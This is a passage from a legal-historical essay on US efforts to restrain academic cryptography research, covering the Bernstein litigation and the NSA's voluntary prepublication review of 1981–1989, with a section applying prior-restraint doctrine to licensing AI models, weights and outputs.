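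In July 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed a proposed revision of the rules. It could not predict whether a court would strike them down or uphold them by reading them narrowly, so it advised the State Department to narrow them itself. In 1984 the office was still citing its 1978 conclusion.

Meanwhile, officials found that the rules worked well as a threat. According to Pierce, officials used the rules in February 1980 to have Soviet scientists disinvited from a conference on computer memory. In August 1982 they forced the removal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Those papers were not about cryptography, so the 1978 opinion did not directly cover them. A rule of doubtful legality can still work if researchers would rather withdraw a paper than pay for a test case.

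### Pierce's case for a narrow statute

Pierce, a law student at Cornell, argued that papers on cryptography were protected speech because the Supreme Court had extended the First Amendment to works of serious scientific value. He considered the export rules a prior restraint that failed the *Freedman* test because the State Department could issue a final refusal without a court order. The Edler judges had thought it enough that a rejected applicant could ask for a review, but Pierce thought they had misread *Freedman*, which requires the government to go to court.

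The remaining defence was national security. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court remarked that a government could surely stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost, but seven of the nine justices accepted that some prior restraints could be lawful. They did not agree on a single test.

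From these and later cases Pierce drew six considerations that seemed to decide the outcome:

- the kind of liberty at stake
- the size of the danger
- the extent of the president's powers in the area
- whether Congress had approved the restraint
- whether government employees or money were involved
- whether the speech disclosed classified information

Academic cryptography, as he defined it, involved no government employees, money or secrets. The danger from publishing it could be serious but varied from paper to paper. Whether the government could restrain publication therefore depended on the president and Congress.

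Pierce used a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Under this scheme, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The 1954 law behind the export rules mentioned "technical data", but its 1976 replacement referred only to "defense articles and defense services", and nobody in Congress explained the change. Neither law mentioned research papers on codes, and Pierce found no evidence that Congress knew of the restraint on publication before its hearings in 1980.

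Pierce also argued that the rules defied Congress, which had twice rejected similar powers. In 1917 it refused to let the president ban the publication of defence information during a war emergency. In 1957 a government commission proposed making it a crime to disclose classified information without permission, and Congress did not enact that either. The second example is weak, because the proposal would have punished people who leaked official secrets, and the cryptographers had no such secrets. But Pierce did not need that example, because even if Congress had merely been silent, the president still lacked the clear authority that might have justified a scheme without safeguards.

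Pierce did not want to leave the NSA without any power. He thought that a paper on codes, unlike a political article, might lose little from a short delay, and he proposed a statute on these terms:

- Congress would define precisely what information the law covered.
- The government would either let a paper appear promptly or go to court.
- In court it would need clear and convincing evidence that the paper would cause serious, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to vital security interests.
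- Only a judge could impose a final ban, and the author would get either an immediate appeal or a suspension of the ban until the appeal ended.
- After two years the author could reopen the case, and the government would have to prove its claim again.

Judges who could not follow the mathematics might defer to the NSA. To prevent that, Pierce suggested a special court with expert judges or trained clerks, like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance warrants. His answer to the problem of defining dangerous topics was weaker. A precise list might itself reveal secrets, so he was willing to accept a looser one, although researchers were already complaining that they could not tell what counted as cryptography. Congress did not enact his proposal.

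### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and a C program, and later wrote out the program's steps in English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the program or the instructions. The Justice Department had objected to this use of the export rules in 1978, but Bernstein still had to sue in 1995.

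The case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California, who held in 1996 that source code, the program text a programmer writes, was protected speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. At about the same time, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own licensing rules. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in 1997 Patel struck down the new rules too, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software.

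Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could reach it. The rules exempted the same code in a printed book but not on a floppy disk, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. Officials could refuse a licence if an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

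In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one. The government had argued that it was regulating what encryption code did, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that cryptographers write it for one another much as mathematicians write equations. It also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove code's protection as speech. The majority noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give the government power to license talking.

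The government also called its rules a law of general application, like a building code. A city could misuse building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely get the chance. The Ninth Circuit majority held that the encryption rules were different because they regularly subjected scientific expression to review by a censor. The rules failed the *Freedman* test because they lacked firm deadlines, clear standards and court review.

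The ruling covered only source code as cryptographers used it, not object code, the translated version that a machine runs. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. The government relaxed its export rules before the larger panel ruled, and the panel never issued a decision. Researchers could publish most of what they had wanted to, and the government avoided a defeat that would have bound it in later disputes.

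### Which parts of an AI system count as speech?

Papers about AI, and source code that researchers share to explain a method, have the best claim to protection. This would include papers on the discoveries of December 2026. A paper explaining how a model found a weakness in a widely used cipher is the kind of publication that the Justice Department thought in 1978 the government could not license. By that reasoning, officials could have asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their methods private but would have struggled to order them to do so.

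Companies that work closely with the government may have given up some of this protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer who had published a book without the clearance he had agreed to seek, even though the book contained no classified information. Pierce thought that accepting government employment, information or money might be enough to reduce a person's rights. An AI company that received weapons knowledge from the NNSA on agreed terms would therefore have a weaker claim than an independent professor to publish as it pleased.

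Model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, are a harder case. The Ninth Circuit majority protected source code because people write it to be read, but nobody reads weights as a text. Weights resemble object code, which the ruling did not cover, and the government's losing argument about function applies better to them than it did to Snuffle. A developer could reply that scientists study weights and exchange them to check one another's results. Bernstein won by relying on sworn statements from cryptographers about how they used code, so a developer would probably need similar statements from AI researchers. Those statements would be more persuasive for an open-weight model than for one that a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to.

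A model's answers look the most like speech, since they are sentences that people read. It is less clear whose speech they are, because no employee of the company chose the words. The case for protecting them as speech is stronger if it rests on the reader's interests. Pierce took the main purpose of the rule against prior restraints to be an informed public, and a reader can learn from an answer whoever or whatever produced it. But requiring a licence to release a model does not ban any particular answer. A law that made companies block answers on listed subjects would be much closer to film censorship. When a company chooses to adopt a hazard filter, there is no government ban to challenge.

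### How a licensing law for models could survive

Executive Order 14409 avoided these questions by ruling out a mandatory licence. If Congress wanted one, it could write the law to avoid the faults that defeated the encryption rules. An act of Congress would put the president's power at its greatest under Jackson's scheme, whereas the export rules had relied on Congress's silence. The law could apply only to the release or sale of model weights above a certain level of ability, and leave papers and source code alone. The government could then argue that the law regulated what a machine can do and applied to every developer, whatever the developer wanted to say.

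Controls on sales abroad would be the easiest to defend. After the Edler ruling, the Office of Legal Counsel separated arrangements to help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology from other disclosures. This distinction helps explain why export powers still appeal to officials, as in the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

If judges still considered the law a prior restraint, it could include the safeguards Pierce wanted, such as a fixed deadline and a duty on the government to prove its case in court. There is some precedent for restraining information that private citizens worked out themselves. In 1979 a federal court used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the design of nuclear weapons. But another publisher released the information, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it.

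The *Progressive* case also shows a practical limit, since a ban on one company's weights would achieve little once a foreign developer released a similar model. The government would also find it difficult to prove its case, because a model's general hacking skill, unlike a troopship's sailing date, threatens no particular target until somebody uses it. If a classified test like the one in Executive Order 14409 became compulsory, developers could not contest a standard they were not allowed to read. Pierce's special court could examine the test in secret, but developers would still have to guess in advance which models it covered.

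Even so, a law limited to the weights of very capable models, with short deadlines and a real chance to win in court, would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than the encryption rules were. The ruling in *Bernstein* supports source code but not weights, and courts have usually deferred to Congress and the president when the two agree on a matter of national security. If Congress extended the law to research papers, it would face the objection that the Justice Department raised in 1978.

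## Agreeing on a voluntary procedure: the study group of 1980 and 1981

Inman first thought of asking Congress for a new law. He told the House Committee on Government Operations in March 1980 that the disputes of his first months as director had convinced him that the NSA "clearly needed additional legislation". His model was the Atomic Energy Act, which lets officials classify nuclear work by any American, even one who has never seen a secret document. When he raised the idea with *Science* in October 1978, he also said he wanted to discuss "what can be done between the two extremes" of classification and academic freedom.

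By the time of the hearing he was asking for less. He had been consulting academics and businesses, and told the committee that they were trying to work out "what kind of regulation, not necessarily what kind of legislation" would serve both sides. The two other witnesses on his panel wanted neither regulation nor legislation. David Kahn, a historian of codes, argued that "no limitation should be placed on the study of cryptography". George Davida, whose cipher device the NSA had briefly made secret in 1978, agreed.

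### Who convened the Study Group and who sat on it

According to Pierce, Inman asked the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, to bring the two sides together. The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, and the NSF paid for it. The group first met on 31 March 1980, eleven days after the hearing.

The study group had nine members. Wallerstein describes them as university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, counts eight academics, most of them mathematicians or computer scientists, and one NSA lawyer, Daniel Schwartz. Davida was a member, and Michael Heyman was a co-chairman, according to the hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations.

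Banks and the makers of encryption equipment had no seat on the study group, although they had much to gain from open research. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study by the research institute SRI International for the Commerce Department, reported that more than two dozen firms were offering encryption equipment by mid-1981. Because these groups were absent, the talks concentrated on what professors would give up, and customers who wanted better codes had to rely on the professors to speak for them.

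Schwartz was a member of the group and the advocate for one side. On 6 May 1980 he sent the others a memorandum on the law. Pierce reports that the NSA told the group the arms-export rules already authorised the agency to restrain publications on cryptography. But Schwartz attached a speech from January 1979 in which Inman said he knew of "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing such work inside the United States. The group also learned that the Justice Department had doubts about the export rules. Members who read all the papers would have seen that the agency's legal position was weaker than its general counsel suggested.

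The academics still had a reason to negotiate, because they might face a statute drafted by the NSA if the talks failed. Landau writes that the NSA told the group it preferred a voluntary agreement but was also considering asking Congress for the power to review papers. The agency cited the arms-export law and the law on secrecy orders as precedents, though Landau points out that neither dealt with publishing private research within the country.

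### Accepting a need for secrecy that members could not test

At first the group did not want national security to limit the options it considered. It later accepted the need for some restrictions as a "working hypothesis", in Wallerstein's phrase. The members did not request or receive security clearances, so they couldn't check whether the hypothesis was true. The NSA could describe the harms it feared but could not show them a case in which one had happened.

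Clearances would have had drawbacks. An academic who accepted secret information on agreed terms might have had to let officials check everything he later wrote on the subject, as the former intelligence officer Frank Snepp was required to do. Eight cleared professors would also have found it hard to persuade their colleagues, because they could not have repeated the evidence that had convinced them personally.

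Rejecting the hypothesis would probably have ended the talks. The group had no way to settle the argument over it, but by accepting it provisionally, they could still design a procedure.

Walling and his co-authors met the same obstacle. Their study grew out of a request in December 1979, when the chairman of a National Security Council subcommittee asked the secretaries of defense and commerce to propose a national policy on cryptography. The SRI team consulted more than 60 experts in the United States and Europe and concluded that a sound policy had to weigh three things:

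- what civilian cryptography could add to the economy and to people's lives
- what it could add to national security in the broadest sense, for example by protecting the country's electronic systems
- what harm it could do to the interception of foreign messages and the protection of American ones

Because the project was unclassified, the team assessed only the first of these. Walling and colleagues thought consensus was impossible on many points. Secrecy was one cause, but they also found that people ranked the threats and opportunities differently, so the choice depended partly on what kind of society people wanted. If that is right, clearances alone would not have brought the Study Group to agreement. The NSA's own directorates had full access to the secrets but still split over Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler in 1978.

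### The compulsory scheme and the voluntary one

The NSA wanted every relevant paper to go through the same review. The group first considered a compulsory system that would have required authors to send the agency all papers on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, before publication. Pierce describes the NSA's proposed legislation, which offered two forms of control, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Under both, anyone who published an article on cryptography without an NSA licence would commit a crime.

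| | The NSA's proposed law | The Study Group's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Sending in a paper | Authors need a licence to publish | The NSA invites authors to submit |
| Subject area | A "core" of cryptologic information, which the proposal left undefined | Areas that the NSA chooses after consulting the technical societies |
| Grounds for objecting | A paper is "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security" | The NSA's judgement, with reasons where feasible |
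| Disagreements | Some form of judicial review | Advice from a five-person panel |
| Publishing anyway | A crime | The author's right |

The legal test in the NSA's proposal was very broad, far broader than the one Pierce later proposed. A good new cipher might make at least one foreign message harder to read, which would arguably be a "discernible" effect, so the NSA could have applied the test to much of the useful work in the field.

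The group rejected a mandatory procedure partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It had assumed some need for the purpose of discussion, but it was unwilling to expose colleagues to criminal penalties on that basis. Members also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a request than with an order.

On 5 January 1981 the group approved a two-year experiment. Combining Wallerstein's and Landau's accounts, the procedure had these steps:

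1. **Defining the area.** The NSA decides which areas of research it wants to see, after consulting the technical societies.
2. **Invitation.** The NSA tells researchers of its interest and invites them to send in their manuscripts.
3. **Submission.** An author who agrees sends the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
4. **Return.** The NSA reads it promptly and returns it. If the agency wants a change, a deletion or a delay, it gives its reasons "to the extent feasible".
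5. **Appeal.** An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a panel of five. The director of the NSA appoints two of them, and the President's science adviser appoints three.
6. **Decision.** The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to take part in the review or accept its result.

In Landau's account, by contrast, the NSA itself would consult the appeal panel before asking an author to withhold a paper or cut part of it. Every such request would have had an outside check, even if the author did not appeal. Landau adds that the panel's members would hold top security clearances and that its advice would not bind the agency.

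Eight of the nine members, including Schwartz, accepted the plan. His vote did not commit the NSA, which accepted the plan only tentatively. Inman's successor wrote to the American Mathematical Society in April 1982 to explain how the agency would run the reviews.

### Davida's minority report

Davida voted against the plan and wrote a dissent, *The Case Against Restraints on Non-governmental Research in Cryptography*. He opposed any restraint, including a voluntary one.

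One of his objections was that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. Factoring is an example. Mathematicians studied it for its own sake long before it had any use in codes, but RSA depends on very large numbers being hard to factor. A fast way to factor them would be both a result in pure mathematics and a way to break RSA. Landau asked whether the NSA meant to suppress work on factoring. Under the group's procedure, the NSA could at least ask to see such work, because the agency made the final decision on which areas to include.

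This objection would have been decisive against the proposed law, since an author could go to prison for misjudging where the boundary lay. It is weaker against a voluntary review, where the worst result of a vague boundary is an unnecessary letter to the NSA. Davida answered that the review would not stay voluntary. He feared it would be a first step towards a compulsory system, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that the country needed controls.

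He had grounds for the second fear. The group had only assumed a need for secrecy, but an official could easily tell Congress that a committee of academics had accepted the need. The first fear is harder to assess. The NSA had already proposed a law, so the danger of compulsion was real, but a voluntary system that seemed to work could have persuaded Congress that a law was unnecessary.

Davida also doubted that the NSA's efforts to control publication were legal, citing the Justice Department's 1978 opinion. He thought that withholding results would harm the direction and quality of research, and that the benefits of open research to the public far outweighed the risks to the agency. He wrote that the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way ...".

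The advice to stay ahead of outside researchers suits only half of the NSA's work. If the agency is ahead, it can replace an American cipher before anyone breaks it, although replacement is slow. But if a foreign government adopts a published cipher that nobody knows how to break, being ahead may not help the NSA read that government's messages.

Landau gives an example that supports Davida's side on the benefits. In 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain using information from intercepted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Long-distance calls travelled by microwave without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could listen. The case shows that unprotected civilian calls could cost the country money. It is weaker evidence for free publication, because the department could have bought scramblers without waiting for academic research.

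The American Council on Education issued the group's report in February 1981. Denning (1981) brought it to computer scientists that July with *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* in *Communications of the ACM*. In October the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* reprinted the report with Davida's dissent, so mathematicians could read both sides before the NSA wrote to their society.

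An advisory subcommittee of the NSF, which had paid for the group, took a view close to Davida's. In July 1981 it called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American researchers' ability and willingness to stay at the forefront of civilian cryptography. It thought cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research, and differed from them because one government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

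### What spoke for each design choice

Taking part was voluntary, which answered the legal doubts, because a government that only asks to see a paper has not banned anything. It also meant that a single uncooperative author could defeat the purpose of the review. The NSA worried most about what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough and reached print before the agency could respond. The agency expected this risk to grow as business interest drew more people into the field. A law would have reduced the risk by covering authors who did not want to cooperate.

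Earlier American experiments with voluntary censorship had mixed results, as Pierce notes:

- During the First World War the government asked reporters to follow its rules on military news. The system largely failed because the same information appeared in publications that had not joined.
- In 1954 the Commerce Department asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic information abroad. Few of them liked the idea, and it had little effect.
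- The Office of Censorship, set up in 1941, issued a narrow code that identified the types of military information that might help the enemy. Compliance was generally good.

The 1941 system had two advantages over the Study Group's. Editors had a short list of what to leave out, and the country was at war. Cryptographers in 1981 had no such list, and many doubted that their papers would help an enemy at all.

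The study group had little choice but to let the NSA define the area of research subject to review, since only the agency knew which results would damage its work. The agency had to consult the technical societies, which was meant to keep the definition from spreading into ordinary mathematics. Consultation was practical because only a few dozen people worked in the field and most of them knew one another. But the societies had no veto, so the agency could still use a broad definition if it was willing to annoy them.

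Under the voluntary procedure, authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. They therefore lost no time, which mattered because their careers depended on being first. The rule was much milder than the delay that the NSF had written into Adleman's grant a month earlier, and closer to MIT's existing practice of sending papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time.

The NSA disliked the rule. By the time NSA staff found a problem, the journal's editor and referees, who didn't need clearances, might already have read the paper. If the author had also mailed copies to colleagues, deleting material from the printed version would protect very little. Reviewing papers before submission would have avoided this, but it would have delayed every author, including the great majority whose work raised no concern.

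The NSA was to explain its objections "to the extent feasible", since a full explanation could reveal the secret it wanted to protect. This wording also allowed the agency to object without giving a reason, which Fred Weingarten of the NSF had refused to accept in 1977. An author who received such an objection would have to either trust the agency or ignore the objection.

The group's remedy for that problem was a panel whose members had security clearances. They could see the secret reasons and tell the author whether they were good ones, which the Study Group itself had been unable to do. The science adviser's three appointees could outvote the NSA director's two, but the executive branch appointed all five members and the professional societies appointed none.

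For patents, Walling and colleagues recommended a more demanding standard, under which the government could impose a secrecy order only after showing that the threat from disclosure exceeded the social, economic and technical benefits. They also wanted both military and civilian interests represented in the decision. The Study Group's panel came closer to this than the existing patent procedure, in which nobody could overrule the agency's opinion. But the group did not require the NSA to prove anything to the panel, and panel members whom officials chose for their clearances might know more about the harm to intelligence than about the needs of banks.

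A two-year trial was easier to accept than a permanent arrangement because the two sides feared opposite precedents. Davida thought researchers who got used to voluntary review would find it harder to resist compulsory review. According to Wallerstein, the NSA also worried about the precedent, presumably because accepting a weak system would make it harder to ask for a stronger one later.

The group gave nobody the job of enforcing the procedure. Publishers remained free to print papers that the NSA had not seen, which spared editors from acting as censors and avoided a quarrel with authors who refused to take part. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests but did not endorse them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading professional body in computer science, encouraged its authors to send their papers to the agency but did not ask whether they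 had done so, so neither its editors nor the NSA had a reliable way to tell how many had ignored the request.

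## Running the reviews and reading the results

Daniel Schwartz left the NSA for private practice in October 1981, around the time the voluntary review formally began. Six months later he gave the review's first results on television, in The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). Authors had submitted about 35 papers. A few had raised problems, but their authors had agreed to minor changes each time, and the agency had not stopped any paper.

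Some researchers had sent the NSA their papers before any procedure existed, though Schwartz said not everyone did so routinely. Davida, who had voted against the plan, said on the same programme that he would send in his papers anyway. He thought the agency could join authors' mailing lists without setting up a formal system.

MIT already worked much as Davida suggested, sending its papers on codes to the NSA and other experts at the same time. It had been more cautious in 1977. According to Landau, after Meyer's letter, MIT's lawyers advised Rivest to stop sending out copies of the RSA paper. He later resumed sending them.

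### Papers and objections, 1981 to 1989

Wallerstein put the total at about 46 papers in an appendix to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (October 1982). The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and both cases ended to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Landau, who counted 35 papers, also reported two cases and wrote that the agency had requested "minor changes".

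*Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, put the total number of papers at about 200 by 1984. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (January 1988) reported more than 500. By then the NSA no longer gave precise figures for its objections. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989).

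| Date of count | Papers | Objections | What happened | Objection rate (exact 95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 35 | 2 | Minor changes | 5.7% (0.7% to 19%) | Landau |
| October 1982 | About 46 | 2 | Both settled | 4.3% (0.5% to 15%) | Wallerstein |
| 1984 | About 200 | 9 | Six papers changed, three withdrawn | 4.5% (2% to 8%) | Office of Technology Assessment |
| January 1988 | Over 500 | "A small number" | At least one author did not publish | Unknown | Landau |
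| August 1989 | Not given | Not given | About 93% approved | About 7%, if every other paper drew an objection | Markoff |

Two objections in 46 papers is 4.3%, but two cases are too few to pin down the underlying rate. Suppose that every paper had the same chance *p* of drawing an objection, independently of the others. The upper end of the interval is the value of *p* at which 46 papers would produce two or fewer objections only 2.5% of the time:

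(1 − p)⁴⁶ + 46p(1 − p)⁴⁵ + 1,035p²(1 − p)⁴⁴ = 0.025

The upper end of the range for the true objection rate is about 15%. The lower end is about 0.5%, a rate at which two or more objections would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The October 1982 results were therefore consistent with anything from one objection in about 200 papers to one in seven.

The objection rate barely changed between 1982 and 1984, but the outcomes became more serious. In April 1982, Schwartz could say that every paper had gone forward. If the two early cases are among the nine, the next 154 or so papers produced seven objections, three of which ended with the paper withdrawn.

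The 93% figure may mean that objections became more common. If it covered all the papers since 1981, and there were about 500, the agency had not approved 35. Nine of those came from the first 200 papers, which leaves 26 from the next 300, or almost 9%, about double the earlier rate. But the spokeswoman may have meant a single year, or counted papers that the agency was still discussing with their authors.

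The agency had promised to return manuscripts promptly, but none of these counts included how long its reviews took, so nobody could check whether it kept the promise.

### How much of the field took part

Wallerstein also wrote that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, which allows a rough estimate of participation. By Schwartz's dating, the formal review had run for about a year when the count of 46 appeared. If the field published fewer than 100 papers in that year, authors submitted more than 46% of them for review.

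The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from January 1981, when the Study Group approved the plan, gives 21 months and fewer than 175 published papers, so the minimum share falls to about 26%. Schwartz's figure of 35 papers in six months, compared with fewer than 50 published, gives a share of more than 70%. Authors may have submitted a backlog of finished work in those first months, since only about 11 more papers had arrived by the October count.

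All three figures depend on some further assumptions:

- The NSA received papers from the same field that Wallerstein was counting. If it also received work on computational complexity, which he may have left out, the true share was lower.
- Each submission was a separate paper that later reached print.
- The field published at a steady pace through the year.
- Authors acted separately. If the 46 included MIT's routine mailings, a single university's policy could account for much of the total.

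Later submissions suggest that participation did not collapse. Even if the 1984 count ran to the end of that year, authors had sent in about 68 papers a year since October 1982. From then until January 1988 the average was at least 75 a year. The field was growing, however, and without a new count of published papers nobody can say whether the share sent to the NSA rose or fell. Markoff reported in 1989 that many universities and corporate research departments cooperated, while some mathematicians did not take part because they saw the arrangement as a threat to the free exchange of ideas.

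### Reasons to distrust a low objection rate

Jim Lehrer, one of the programme's presenters, asked Schwartz whether the absence of suppressed papers proved the NSA's concern unfounded. Schwartz answered that six months was too short to judge, and that the agency had thought some papers would do harm as submitted. The evidence is also limited because both men were discussing only the papers that authors had chosen to send.

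Authors who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit their papers. Suppose the field produced 100 papers in the first year and the NSA saw 46. If the other 54 were equally likely to draw an objection, the agency would have objected to two or three of them. If they were twice as likely, it would have objected to about five, and the review would have missed more problem papers than it found.

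Topics that researchers avoided are even harder to count, because someone who drops an idea leaves no manuscript. Landau's earlier article gives one indirect measure. After the new funding arrangements began, cryptology proposals to the NSF rose by 10%, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This is evidence against a general move away from the field, but it would not show a shift within cryptography towards subjects the NSA cared less about. Landau also thought two years was too short a period to judge.

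Opinions differed for years afterwards. In 1988 Landau reported that some computer scientists found even voluntary submission chilling, though there was less tension than a decade earlier. Davida told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. These accounts may all be accurate, since a field can grow even if some researchers give up a line of work.

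The counts also don't show how much harm the objections prevented, so any or all of the nine challenges reported by 1984 may have been unnecessary. Lehrer asked Schwartz whether the unedited papers would have done serious damage. Schwartz said nobody could judge that, because in cryptology it was often impossible to trace who had read a paper and what they had done with it.

The harm to science is just as difficult to trace. On the same programme, William Carey, who ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, compared research to billiards, with an idea changing as it bounces off one scientist after another. If he was right, withdrawing a paper means science also loses the work that other people would have built on it. Schwartz replied that the review had so far had very little effect on what authors published. His answer was fair for the first 35 papers, but it would not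 have applied to the three withdrawn by 1984.

### The "blockbuster" paper

According to Wallerstein, the NSA was "not entirely satisfied" with the arrangement in 1982, even though it had settled both of its problem cases. The agency still worried most about the "blockbuster" paper, a rare breakthrough that the review might miss. A low objection rate did little to ease that worry, because one such paper could do more damage than all the others together.

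Two hundred papers without a blockbuster would not have settled the matter either. If 1.5% of papers were blockbusters, 200 papers would still include none about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That rate would mean three blockbusters every two years in a field producing 100 papers a year. The real rate was probably far lower, but the review could not have shown that.

The NSA could contain a blockbuster paper only if the author sent it in, the reviewer saw its importance, the author agreed to hold it back, and few other people already had a copy. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the agency would have succeeded about 24% of the time. The 70% is only an illustration, but the agency had little reason for optimism. Its reviewers had missed the threat in Rivest's grant application, and under the new procedure journals received papers as soon as the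 agency did.

The NSA could reasonably consider the review courteous and efficient and still want something stronger. Compulsory submission would have improved the first of the four chances but not the second, and it could have made authors less willing to talk.

### The verdicts of 1982 and 1984

Wallerstein described a procedure that worked, with reservations on the NSA's side. Two years later Pierce wrote that it "has failed". He gave these reasons:

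- The researchers whom the Study Group hoped to attract had "all but officially ignored" the proposal.
- Many of them thought it infringed academic freedom and disliked the NSA's power to censor their work.
- The plan did not bind the NSA, which had responded to the lack of cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws.

The first reason is the weakest. Pierce took it from *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's book on the NSA, which came out in 1982 when the review was new. Authors had sent in about 200 papers by the time Pierce's article appeared, or within months of it. A few dozen people worked in the field when Wallerstein described it, so it is very unlikely that most of them were ignoring the request. The threat to enforce restrictive laws comes from the same page of Bamford's book, so two of the three reasons depend on one source.

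His evidence of dissatisfaction is better, although it shows what people thought of the plan, not whether they took part. He cited Davida's dissent and a protest by a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors that also objected to other government controls. Yet Davida said he would send in his papers despite opposing the plan. The Office of Technology Assessment found that some participants thought the process reasonably satisfactory.

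Pierce's argument about the NSA's aims was stronger. The agency wanted uniform review, which a voluntary system could not guarantee however many authors joined, so by that standard the review had failed from the start. Wallerstein reported the outcomes of submitted cases, a much easier standard to meet. Judging by the evidence from 1984, the review let the agency communicate with most researchers in a small field, but it could not be relied on to stop publication.

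Landau's 1988 article describes a benefit of that channel that a count of objections would miss. In July 1986 Adi Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat of the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. That summer they lectured on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the three to warn every American they had told about the method that disclosing it could mean two years in prison.

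The NSA's cryptologists knew that the work was foreign and already public, but the Army's reviewers apparently did not. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The agency would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their work behind the scenes. Landau thought the order would probably have ended without the NSA's help. Landau also suggested that the agency had a motive to help, because it could follow its competitors' work much more easily if they kept sending it their papers.

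Accounts differ on how long the arrangement lasted. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, but Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade. Both could be right if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors stopped sending them.

### Inman and Hellman look back

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm had been smaller than he feared, which he attributed to a lack of customers outside governments: "You had a supply but no demand for it."

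That claim is too strong as a description of business. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1987 that Citibank had more than 4,000 encrypted links overseas, and according to the National Research Council, the NSA had certified more than 400 encryption products by 1986. But those products used DES, whose key the NSA had helped to shorten. Their sales are not evidence that academic papers had caused the agency to lose any foreign intelligence.

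Hellman added that people who did use strong codes often made mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, which let an intelligence agency read their messages anyway. If both men were right that users' behaviour explains the outcome, the NSA would have kept much of its access even if no author had sent it a paper, and the review deserves little credit for the limited damage.

Inman had also come to worry about the opposite danger, that weak security outside government could badly harm the country. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design as proof. Hellman had warned of something similar in 1977, but he took no pleasure in being right. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had listened to his ego during the dispute, believing he would never have more influence on society.

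The atomic bomb documentary *The Day After Trinity* later changed how Hellman saw this. Some of the scientists in it had kept working after Germany's defeat and found their reasons afterwards. Hellman still thought he would have done most of what he did, but he vowed never to decide that way again. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough wants people to know about it and is not a neutral judge of whether to publish. The NSA was not neutral either, since its staff would have to deal with any code they could not break. The agreement of two friendly former opponents decades later is useful testimony, but it cannot replace records made at the time.

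### Records to keep from the first day

A reviewer who wanted to know whether a voluntary scheme worked would need to collect much more than the NSA published:

- Count every paper that appears in the field each year, including those whose authors did not send them in, and publish the share that went through review.
- Log requests from every government office in one place. In 1989 Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed a paper by Ralph Merkle, who now worked for them, and preferred that it not appear. The agency told Markoff that it had no record of a review. Xerox had shown officials the paper while seeking an export licence, so the request may have come through another office.
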